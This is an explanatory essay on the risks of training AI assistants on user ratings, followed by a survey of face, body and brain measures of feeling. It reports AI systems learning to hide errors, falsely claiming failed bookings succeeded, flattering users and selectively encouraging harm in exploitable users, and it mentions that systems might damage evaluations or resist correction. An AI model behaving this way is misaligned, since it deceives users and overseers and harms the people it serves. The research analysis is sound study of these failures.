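| Tries, and logs any error | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |
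| Stops | 1 | −2 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the user would be better off if the agent logged them.

The general result follows from similar arithmetic. How good a behaviour looks equals how good it is, plus the average amount by which people overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If training prefers a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worse, people must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to reduce underestimation. They prove that at least one must occur when what happened fully determines what the person sees and neither of the two behaviours being compared is both truly best and best-looking.

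In the software example, the user can prevent deception by being more suspicious. If they think an empty log has more than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure, logging errors looks better than hiding them. But suspicion can also lead the agent to attempt an installation when it should stop. If the installation has only a 20% chance of success, stopping is the better choice and is worth 1. But a user who is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore does better in training by attempting the installation without hiding errors, which is worth −1 on average.

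Alice's case is a little different because she experienced the day herself. But at eleven at night she can judge only what she remembers, much as the user can judge only what is in the log. An assistant trained on her judgements could learn to produce days that she remembers as good. If it instead sends her a long list of everything it did for her, when she would rather have had some peace, that is closer to overjustification.

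The comparison is imperfect because Lang and colleagues assume that the person lacks some information but reasons sensibly from what they have, while the students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial was longer and didn't use that knowledge properly. The model also leaves out systems that tell people how things went. If the assistant messages Alice at 10:55 to say she has had a lovely day, it changes her evidence directly, which could make the problem worse.

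### Won't people notice and fix it?

People often notice when a measure leads to absurd results. In the early 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet with a method he had invented for finding the best solution under many constraints. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

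Institutions can catch less obvious failures too. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) mentions CompStat, a system that used crime statistics to manage police work in New York. Some people tampered with the figures but were eventually found out. Clarke thinks such tampering may be harder to catch in machine learning systems, which are difficult to interpret. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replies that these systems are easier to interpret than people, so the difficulty shouldn't matter much if they replace individual workers rather than whole institutions.

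In a comment on Paul Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. Christiano expects people to avoid the most blatant failures, such as a system taking control of its own sensors, for a long time, because a weaker AI could probably spot the early signs.

These are good reasons to expect people to correct many bad measures. But we know about Dantzig's vinegar and the CompStat tampering because someone caught them, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often similar problems go unnoticed. Dantzig's problem was also easy to spot, since anyone can see that a person can't consume 500 gallons of vinegar.

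To check Alice's ratings, the developer would probably ask her again in a different way, perhaps in a long private interview. Her second answer also contains her experience and some error, so R₂ = E + D₂. Comparing the two answers gives

R − R₂ = (E + D) − (E + D₂) = D − D₂

Alice's experience cancels out when the developer compares her two answers. If the assistant has raised both by 3, they match and the developer finds nothing wrong. If it has raised only the first, the developer sees a gap of 3 but needs another reason to believe the interview. There may be a good one, since Alice has less cause to be polite to an interviewer who doesn't work for the company. But training the assistant on the interviews would give it an incentive to control those answers too.

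This is a version of Christiano's reply to the objection. He expects that once patching the measures becomes too complicated for people, they will have to do it by trial and error as well, which again means pursuing something they can measure.

What people do is also evidence of their experience, as in Kaiser and Oswald's surveys. If Alice's ratings rise to 9 but she cancels her subscription, the developer has a reason to doubt the ratings without asking her for another report. This check works best if she can easily leave and the assistant hasn't also been trained to keep her subscribed.

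Even when people suspect a problem, they may not fix it. Clarke gives five reasons: companies and governments that stop using a flawed system may fall behind their rivals, people who profit from it may oppose regulation, it may be unclear whether the system does more harm than good, society may come to depend on it, and the AI systems may resist correction. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself, but they only partly analyse when this would happen.

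When the target is feelings, it seems especially hard to tell whether there is a problem at all. Suppose Alice's average rating rises from 6 to 8 over a year, but her sister thinks she seems flat. The developer has 365 ratings as evidence that the assistant is working and only the sister's impression as evidence against it.

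## Evidence from AI systems trained on users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh good ratings against a few people's unease, like the developer with Alice's 365 ratings and her worried sister. The small number of users who tried a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. Four days after the release began, it started withdrawing the update because the model flattered people too much.

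### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains updates like this one on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI believes that this signal and some other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Alice asks the chatbot whether to send an angry email to her boss. On the main signal, a candid answer scores 8 and a flattering one scores 6. On the thumbs signal, they score 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

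candid: 8 − 3w
flattering: 6 + 3w

At w = 0.2, the candid answer scores 7.4 and the flattering answer scores 6.6. Once w passes one third, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the main signal still counts for more than the thumbs ratings.

The released model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was a weak check on the new signal.

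The episode is flawed as an experiment, though, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data at the same time. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figure for how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It also says that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after release, before it concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, so ratings may have helped to reveal the problem as well as cause it.

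### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a model learns mainly from ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on these ratings.

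In one setting, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give bad feedback if the assistant mentions it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. Lang and colleagues had shown theoretically why training might favour an agent that hides a failed installation, and this model learned to do something very similar.

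In this setting, the researchers had arranged for every booking to fail, so they could tell that the ratings rose while the answers became less true.

In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Some of these users are "gameable", meaning they can give good ratings to harmful encouragement. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

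A simplified calculation shows why training would produce this. In it, a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and gameable users are assumed to always reward encouragement, while the others always reward good advice.

| What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00 |

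Targeting scores highest, but only 0.04 above good advice. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement and have little reason to look for the 2% of users being targeted. On standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted these users also scored about the same as the original. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some settings, but sometimes led to harmful behaviour that was harder to spot.

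When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a developer who read the reasoning to check whether the assistant cared about people's well-being would have been reassured.

The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic, because users who take a harmful step in it go on to have a good time and rate the assistant more highly. The experiments show that a model can quickly learn to identify users who reward harmful advice, even when such users are rare and the model starts out well behaved, but not how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen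 and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes settings, where trained models misled people about whether the models' answers were correct.

### How people rate a flattering answer

The clearest evidence of how real people react to flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first checked how often existing models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only posts where the community judged that they were. On average, 11 models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

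They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined that they were the person in one of four such disputes and read an AI model's verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds chatting with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Chance decided whether each person got a sycophantic model, which took their side, or a non-sycophantic one, which didn't. Afterwards, they answered questions on seven-point scales. Compared with the other group, people who got the sycophantic model gave these answers:

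| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Would use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The measure of participants' willingness to repair combined three questions: whether they should apologise, whether they should do something to make things better, and whether they should change something about themselves. The gap is between how participants rated the answer and what they intended to do. The study did not measure whether they later apologised.

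The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from flattery. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Eight rounds of such criticism might well lead people to rate the model lower and feel more inclined to apologise. Neither experiment had a group that talked to a balanced adviser or to nobody. The results show that people prefer a model that backs them to one that condemns them, but not how either would compare with a tactful, honest model.

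A related problem is that being less willing to apologise may not always be a harm. In the four imagined disputes, other people thought the user was wrong, so an apology was probably a good idea. For the live chats, however, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Developers may not be able to detect the problem by asking users better questions. Participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest about as often as they described the other model that way, so a survey question such as "Was the assistant unbiased?" probably wouldn't have distinguished the two. Their answers did differ, however. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

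### Ratings and later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to assess each conversation's *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm someone's belief that colleagues are spying on them, or write an entire break-up message for the user to send.

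Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was still above average if users had taken on a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs.

Sharma and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the difference. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false, so they have no reason to be unhappy with the conversation. But the signs of a misguided action often include regret. For instance, some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them and they wished they had trusted their own judgement.

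Ratings do seem to fall once people recognise a mistake, but developers mostly collect them before that. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, only 0.018%, or about one in 5,500, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because a person who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to mention it. If Alice gives a draft a thumbs-up on Friday and falls out with her sister over it on Saturday, the training data will probably include the thumbs-up but not the falling-out.

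The study can't show that users preferred the harmful behaviour. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The classifier is another source of error. Its label was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so an error of one level could move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate" and into the group of interest.

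Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to a chatbot. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. They then used a reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the groups grew, though it should have risen if the reward model favoured such answers.

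This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. The reward model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't show the strong preference for disempowering answers that the raw thumbs ratings might suggest. But it didn't remove those answers either. A comparison with an ideal selector, which avoided disempowering answers whenever it could, showed that the 32 candidates often included something better.

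### Did the flattered people feel worse?

None of these studies measured people's feelings independently of what they said or did, and some didn't collect reports of feelings at all. A user who gives a thumbs-up is answering a question like "Was this a good reply?" rather than "How do you feel?", so the results apply only loosely to an assistant that asks Alice about her day.

Flattery may well have made people feel better. If Alice has argued with her sister and a chatbot assures her that she was right, she may go to bed happier. Her higher rating would then reflect a higher E in R = E + D. But a rating that is accurate about that evening could still be misleading about the following month, when she might be worse off because she never apologised and the two of them stopped speaking.

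In some of the conversations about persecution, however, the ratings may have captured only part of what users felt. A person who believes that their family and the police are watching them may be grateful to a chatbot that takes this seriously, and may also be terrified. A thumbs-up would record only the gratitude. The ratings can't show whether this happened to any particular user, and it would be a mistake to assume that everyone in a harmful conversation was suffering.

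The booking experiment avoids this uncertainty because a booking either exists or doesn't. It is good evidence that training can separate ratings from the facts they are supposed to reflect. Applying that conclusion to feelings means assuming that feelings are at least as hard for a rating system to track as a failed booking. That seems reasonable when an outsider rates someone else's mood, but it is less obvious when Alice rates her own, since she has some access to how she feels and the simulated user had no access to the booking tool.

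Studies that ask about well-being directly come closer to the right target. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for AI systems that improve people's long-term well-being, cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI system but their well-being didn't improve. People who followed the advice probably thought it was worth following, so the result suggests that a system can win people's confidence without improving their lives. But these researchers also had to rely on what participants said about their well-being.

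### When a report is better than engagement

A developer who stops using ratings needs something else to train on, and the easiest replacement is often engagement, such as how long people use a product, how many messages they send and whether they come back. For some purposes, engagement would be worse than ratings.

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of Claude users who consulted it compulsively, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about everything from medical problems to what to do next that morning. Some said they couldn't function without it. Others kept returning after saying they meant to manage on their own. If success were measured by the number of messages, these people would count as the system's greatest success. Their own statements suggest the opposite, and anyone who wanted to help them would surely give those statements more weight than the message count.

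The experiments by Cheng and colleagues may show the same thing. Flattery raised people's intention to use the model again by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, and their rating of its quality by about 0.5 to 0.6 points. Training on repeat use might therefore have rewarded flattery somewhat more than training on quality ratings. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is small, the researchers didn't test it, and the intention to return was also self-reported.

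We have good reason to expect reports to do better in cases like these, because people often do things that they wish they did less. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys scrolling through social media with a bag of snacks while knowing that it isn't good for them. The person's phone records an hour of use whether or not they wish they had spent it differently. They can express that wish only if they are asked a question such as "Are you glad you spent the hour like that?"

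Products can also raise engagement without offering people anything they want more. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) mentions autoplay on a video service as one of many features outside the recommendation algorithm that a designer could change. If the next episode starts by itself, viewing time may go up because stopping takes effort, and an hour watched for that reason adds as much to the total as an hour watched by someone who loves the programme.

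Engagement is still a useful measure, since a drop in use can show that good ratings were merely polite. Engagement and ratings fail in different ways, so a developer learns most when they conflict. If messages and ratings both rise but more people say they want to cut down, something is probably wrong.

Ratings also work well when the person can judge the result immediately. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences has worked for following instructions, explaining things clearly and writing code that runs. Even in the therapy experiment, the model kept giving sound advice to users who rewarded it.

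### Asking again after days or weeks

If people give a thumbs-up too early, an obvious remedy is to ask them later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note on the withdrawn update, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer an optional mode aimed at the user's long-term well-being, and that willing users answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate systems, and would train on them only after researchers had validated the questions.

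Suppose a user keeps asking a chatbot why someone she likes hasn't replied. Each time, the chatbot answers "They're probably just busy," which is kind and earns a good rating. After six weeks, she may wish that somebody had helped her face the situation sooner. Her ratings of the individual answers would all be good, but asking her in week seven could reveal this regret.

The practical difficulty is connecting one answer in week seven with hundreds of earlier replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to do this, which vary widely in the resources they need. The one that needs the fewest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. The sycophantic model in the live chats rarely did the latter. But researchers would first have to show that such features lead to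 better outcomes when they come from a chatbot.

The most expensive way is to compare whole series of conversations and favour those that ended with less regret. Between the two is a model that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts the eventual answer. Training can then give each reply credit for how much it changes the prediction. Say that the model starts by predicting that Alice will answer 5 next week. After the assistant's first reply the prediction is 6, after the second it is 4, and when next week comes she actually answers 7. The credits are

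(6 − 5) + (4 − 6) + (7 − 4) = 1 − 2 + 3 = 2

The intermediate predictions cancel out, which leaves Alice's answer minus the starting prediction, 7 − 5. Only the final answer affects the total, so the assistant can't gain by dragging out the conversation or making the prediction jump up and down. This solves the problem of assigning credit, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, it leaves open whether the final answer is the right goal.

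Delayed answers are also noisy, because much else happens in a week. Van der Maden and colleagues observe that well-being changes slowly while developers update AI systems quickly, and that changes in someone's well-being are hard to trace to one feature of a product. Suppose answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a better chatbot would raise their average by 0.1 points. A developer would then need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold. If one person in ten answers the survey, the developer would have to ask about 125,000 people. OpenAI, which reported 500 million weekly users in its note on the update, could easily survey that many. If Alice's answers varied as much, her assistant would need more than two centuries of weekly answers from her to detect the same improvement.

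Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups would be noisy and could intrude on people's privacy. They reply that companies already shape people's long-term outcomes by optimising for engagement, and nobody checks the results. That is a strong argument for using delayed surveys to *evaluate* a chatbot. Even a noisy survey can reveal a large harm, and the GPT-4o trial might have gone differently if OpenAI had asked its testers again a month later.

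The argument is weaker for training. A delayed answer is a retrospective report, so it depends on memory and on how people use the scale. The delay also gives the assistant more time to influence the answer. An assistant that talks to Alice every day for a month could raise her rating by improving her month or by gradually persuading her that it had gone well. Williams and colleagues trained their models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve.

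Waiting also changes what the answer is about. Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly enough to include a painful gym session that the athlete is proud of, and they suggest measuring things like regret and progress towards goals. Those are good things to ask about someone's life, but Alice can regret an evening she enjoyed, or be glad she went to her friend's funeral. A developer who wants to know how she felt would learn less from her regret than from her answer that evening.

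Anderson and colleagues want researchers to validate the follow-up questions before anyone trains on them. Researchers could partly check answers about regret or progress towards a goal against what people go on to do. Answers about feelings are usually compared with another set of answers, unless a measurement of the brain or body can provide an independent check.

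## Measuring experience without asking

People often learn how someone feels without asking. Alice's sister thought she seemed flat, judging by her face and voice. If a machine could read such signs well, a developer could train on them instead of the nightly app rating.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed something similar for machines far more intelligent than people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recogniser into more complex machines to supply their reward, which would be positive when people are happy and negative when people are unhappy. Hibbard saw a danger in reducing this to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness could raise it by causing the deaths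 of unhappy people.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objects that the question absurdly assumes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is easier than sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile". The machine must do both, and its training examples may not determine how to sort them. For example, there are 2³ = 8 possible pictures made of three black or white pixels, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If people label five of the pictures, the other three could each be in either group, which leaves eight sortings that fit every label. Yudkowsky's own example is a picture with 65,536 pixels, for which any realistic set of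 labels leaves an enormous number of possible sortings. The machine's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and people may hate the result when the machine encounters something that wasn't in the photographs.

Hibbard has a point, because a capable machine could surely learn to distinguish a smiley from a person if its training covered the difference. But the combination he finds absurd is possible in his own 2001 design, where a simple machine learns the recogniser and a far more complex one acts on it. The complex machine could distinguish the two and still be rewarded for making a smiley.

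A perfect recogniser of smiles wouldn't be enough either. Yudkowsky argues that a machine can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak, but can fix their faces into permanent smiles once it is strong enough. Alice's assistant had the same incentive to influence her answer instead of improving her day.

Hibbard has revised his proposal more than once. His email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) quotes a version from 2004 in which the recogniser keeps learning, and the people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing with it. Their agreement is a kind of report, so this version no longer avoids reports. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he concedes that his first idea might lead machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness. He now proposes asking a simulation of each person to score possible futures from 0 to 1. The simulation is of Alice as she is today,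 so the machine can't raise the score by changing what she will like later. But the simulated Alice would only see and hear the future, not live through it, so she would have to judge how her future self felt from the outside, as her sister does.

### What faces and bodies show

A smile is a fairly weak sign of happiness, even when no machine is manipulating people's faces. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The reported intensity of the emotion correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the expression.

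A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), uses the same figures to argue that the link is substantial, because it is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

A correlation can be large by that standard and still be too weak for guessing how one person feels. If two quantities have a correlation of r, the best straight-line prediction of one from the other has a typical error √(1 − r²) times that of always guessing the average. For r = 0.30 this factor is about 0.95, so a camera would reduce the assistant's error by only about 5%.

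Faces are more informative when researchers compare the same person's expressions across emotionally intense moments. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, found that feelings and expressions correlated within players at 0.58 for positive feelings after won points and 0.64 for negative feelings after lost ones. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the error by 20%. Alice probably shows less emotion in a budget meeting than a tennis player does after losing a point.

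Facial expressions also depend on who is watching. Researchers have often taken the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

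Actors don't use a standard set of faces to portray emotions either. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors read detailed scenarios and then posed for photographs. Of 13 kinds of emotion, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. The result for happiness gives Hibbard's plan some support.

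A developer would most like to know how likely a smiling person is to be happy. Nobody can work this out without knowing how often people smile when they aren't happy, and Barrett and colleagues point out that most studies don't report this kind of figure.

Heart rate is harder to fake than a smile, but Barrett and colleagues say that bodily measures don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Alice's pulse may rise because she is frightened, delighted or running for a bus. Which signals look useful also depends on what researchers are trying to predict. Gao and colleagues describe a study in which psychological features were better at predicting reported stress, and behavioural signals at predicting bodily arousal. They doubt that arousal inferred from heart rate reliably measures mental well-being.

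### Building a brain measure of pain

Pain is a good test of whether brain scans can do better, because researchers can safely cause it with heat at a controlled temperature. The best-known measure is the *neurologic pain signature*, which the neuroscientist Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. It uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to activity in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels.

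Wager and colleagues built it by scanning 20 people while applying heat that ranged from harmless warmth to pain, and asking them to rate each stimulus. They then used a statistical procedure to give each voxel a weight so that the weighted activity would predict the ratings, which means the training labels were the participants' own reports.

The score for a new scan is a sum over voxels:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

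Here a is the change in a voxel's activity and w is its weight. Suppose there are three voxels, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. If painful heat changes their activity by 4, 1 and 2, the score is 2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.6. If harmless warmth changes it by 1, 1 and 2, the score is 0.1.

*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises four laboratory studies in which the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and upsetting images related to social rejection, in 90–100% of the people tested. The signature's response also tracked people's ratings more closely than it tracked the heat, and the opioid painkiller remifentanil substantially reduced that response.

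These are averages under favourable conditions, and a broader test gave lower figures. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied the signature to 18 studies of 15 people each, six involving pain and twelve involving negative emotion or mental control. The signature detected 73% of the painful cases and ruled out 92% of the others.

At those rates, many positive results would be wrong if most of the people scanned weren't in pain. Suppose a clinic scans 1,000 people and 100 of them are in pain. The signature would flag 73 of those 100, but also 72 of the other 900, so about half of the flagged people would be pain-free.

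It is less clear whether brain responses can show that one person feels more pain than another. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* reports that people who rated the same heat as more painful didn't show correspondingly stronger brain activity. Its researchers also used the signature to check for a link they might have missed. But *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between pain ratings and brain activity in data from 1,046 people, for laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pain.

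Researchers usually measure pain sensitivity from ratings, so people's habits in using the scale could explain part of its link with brain responses. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the brain responses were more closely related to sensitivity to pain than to sensitivity to touch. A general habit of choosing high numbers should affect both ratings. If the result holds up, scans might one day help show whether Ben's 7 for a burn means the same as Alice's.

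### When a placebo lowers the rating but not the signature

In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, researchers gave 392 people a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. It clearly reduced the heat pain they reported. It also reduced the mechanical pain they reported, even though they had received no conditioning for it. The neurologic pain signature did not fall for either kind of pain.

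Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager had found a similar result in 2018, in data from 603 people across 20 studies. Placebos lowered pain ratings by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but the signature response by less than a tenth.

Suppose Alice takes a sugar pill for a burn and her pain rating drops from 6 to 4, but her signature doesn't change. She may really feel better, if the signature mostly reflects how the brain handles signals from the injury and her feeling also depends on what the brain does afterward. She may feel the same but give a lower rating to please the doctor. Or the burn may feel as intense as before but bother her less, a change that a single pain rating can't describe.

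Several findings count against the idea that people report less pain after a placebo only to be polite. According to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, a whole-brain analysis of the same 20 studies found that placebos reduced activity in the insula, the habenula and parts of the thalamus, which are involved in processing pain. In the newer experiment, the placebo also reduced a second brain measure, the stimulus intensity independent pain signature. Someone who was only being polite when choosing a number would have no reason to show a different brain response while the heat was applied.

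The second measure is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because researchers built it to predict the variation in pain ratings that the stimulus and the first signature don't explain. When ratings fall and the first signature doesn't, we should often expect the second measure to fall too, whether or not the person feels better.

The answer may depend on how the placebo works. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates* compares 147 people who received only verbal instructions with 268 who also went through conditioning, which teaches people to associate the treatment with relief. Its title indicates that the two kinds of placebo affect the brain differently, and politeness might explain more of the reported relief from one kind than from the other.

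If Alice's assistant confidently tells her that a walk will ease her headache, her rating may improve while a signature of this kind doesn't. A developer would then reward the encouragement if they trained on ratings, but not if they trained on the signature. To choose correctly, the developer would need to know which measure had followed her pain.

### Implants that follow pain and mood

Electrodes implanted in the brain can record for months while a person lives at home, which an MRI scanner can't do. In 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported on four people with chronic pain who had electrodes in two regions near the front of the brain. The participants rated their pain several times a day, and the researchers trained a separate model for each person that could predict from the recordings whether that person's pain was high or low.

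Adaptive stimulation is also triggered by readings of brain activity. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues treated a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They found amygdala activity that accompanied worse symptoms and set an implant to stimulate another brain region whenever it detected that activity. Her symptoms improved quickly. But this was a single patient, and the researchers used symptom ratings both to choose which activity to detect and to judge whether the treatment worked.

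Brain signals and clinical ratings can disagree, as they did in a case from Alagapan and colleagues (2023). They recorded brain signals from people receiving deep brain stimulation for depression and looked for a change between the early weeks, when the patients were ill, and the later weeks, when they had recovered. One patient later relapsed, and that patient's signal had shifted back towards the earlier pattern about a month before the clinical ratings got worse.

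The signal may have reflected the patient's misery before the ratings did, or the brain may have changed first and the misery followed. The signal would be a useful warning in either case, but it would be a better measure than the ratings of how the patient felt that month only if the patient was already miserable then.

### The calibration circle

All of these brain measures depend on reports. Researchers look for a pattern that matches what people say about their pain or mood, and they call it a measure of pain or mood because of this match. If the pattern and the reports later disagree, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the pattern over the reports.

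Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem for faces. Every test of whether a scowl expresses anger compares the scowl with a judgement by the person, the researcher or an onlooker that the person is angry. They call a match "consensus" and object when people call it "accuracy". Software that recognises physical activity doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check whether a person is walking by watching them. Gao and colleagues give accuracies of 83–100% for such software.

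The measure also depends on the choice of labels. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing pain signatures failed to predict people's facial expressions in response to painful heat. The researchers then trained a new signature on those expressions, and it hardly overlapped with the older ones. We can't tell from the scans alone whether the ratings or the facial expressions better reflected the pain people felt.

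The earlier equation R = E + D helps to show when a brain measure could improve on its labels. Let B be a brain scan. A model that predicts ratings from scans as accurately as possible outputs

average R given B = (average E given B) + (average D given B)

If D comes only from random slips, its average for any scan is zero. The model's output is then the average pain of people with that scan, which may well be closer to Alice's pain than her own careless rating. But if people understate their pain when they are anxious, and the anxiety shows up in the scan, the model will learn to understate their pain too.

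A developer can therefore trust the scan over the report in some cases. Suppose an athlete denies being in pain because she wants to stay in the match, but her scan shows a strong pain signature. The developer has good reason to doubt her answer, and the signature has generally matched the reports of people who had no reason to lie. The placebo case is harder because nobody knows whether the ratings are wrong.

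Similar reasoning applies to people who can't answer at all. In *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) call self-report the long-standing gold standard for measuring pain. They wanted a measure for patients who can't communicate, and trained a model on people who can. According to the review *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain*, the model classified 86.6% of cases correctly in cross-validation and 74.6% in a held-out test. Using such a model on a patient who can't communicate assumes that pain looks much the same in that patient's brain as in the brains of the people it was trained on.

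### How thermometers escaped

Physicists once faced a similar circular problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature, which they were hoping to measure with the mercury.

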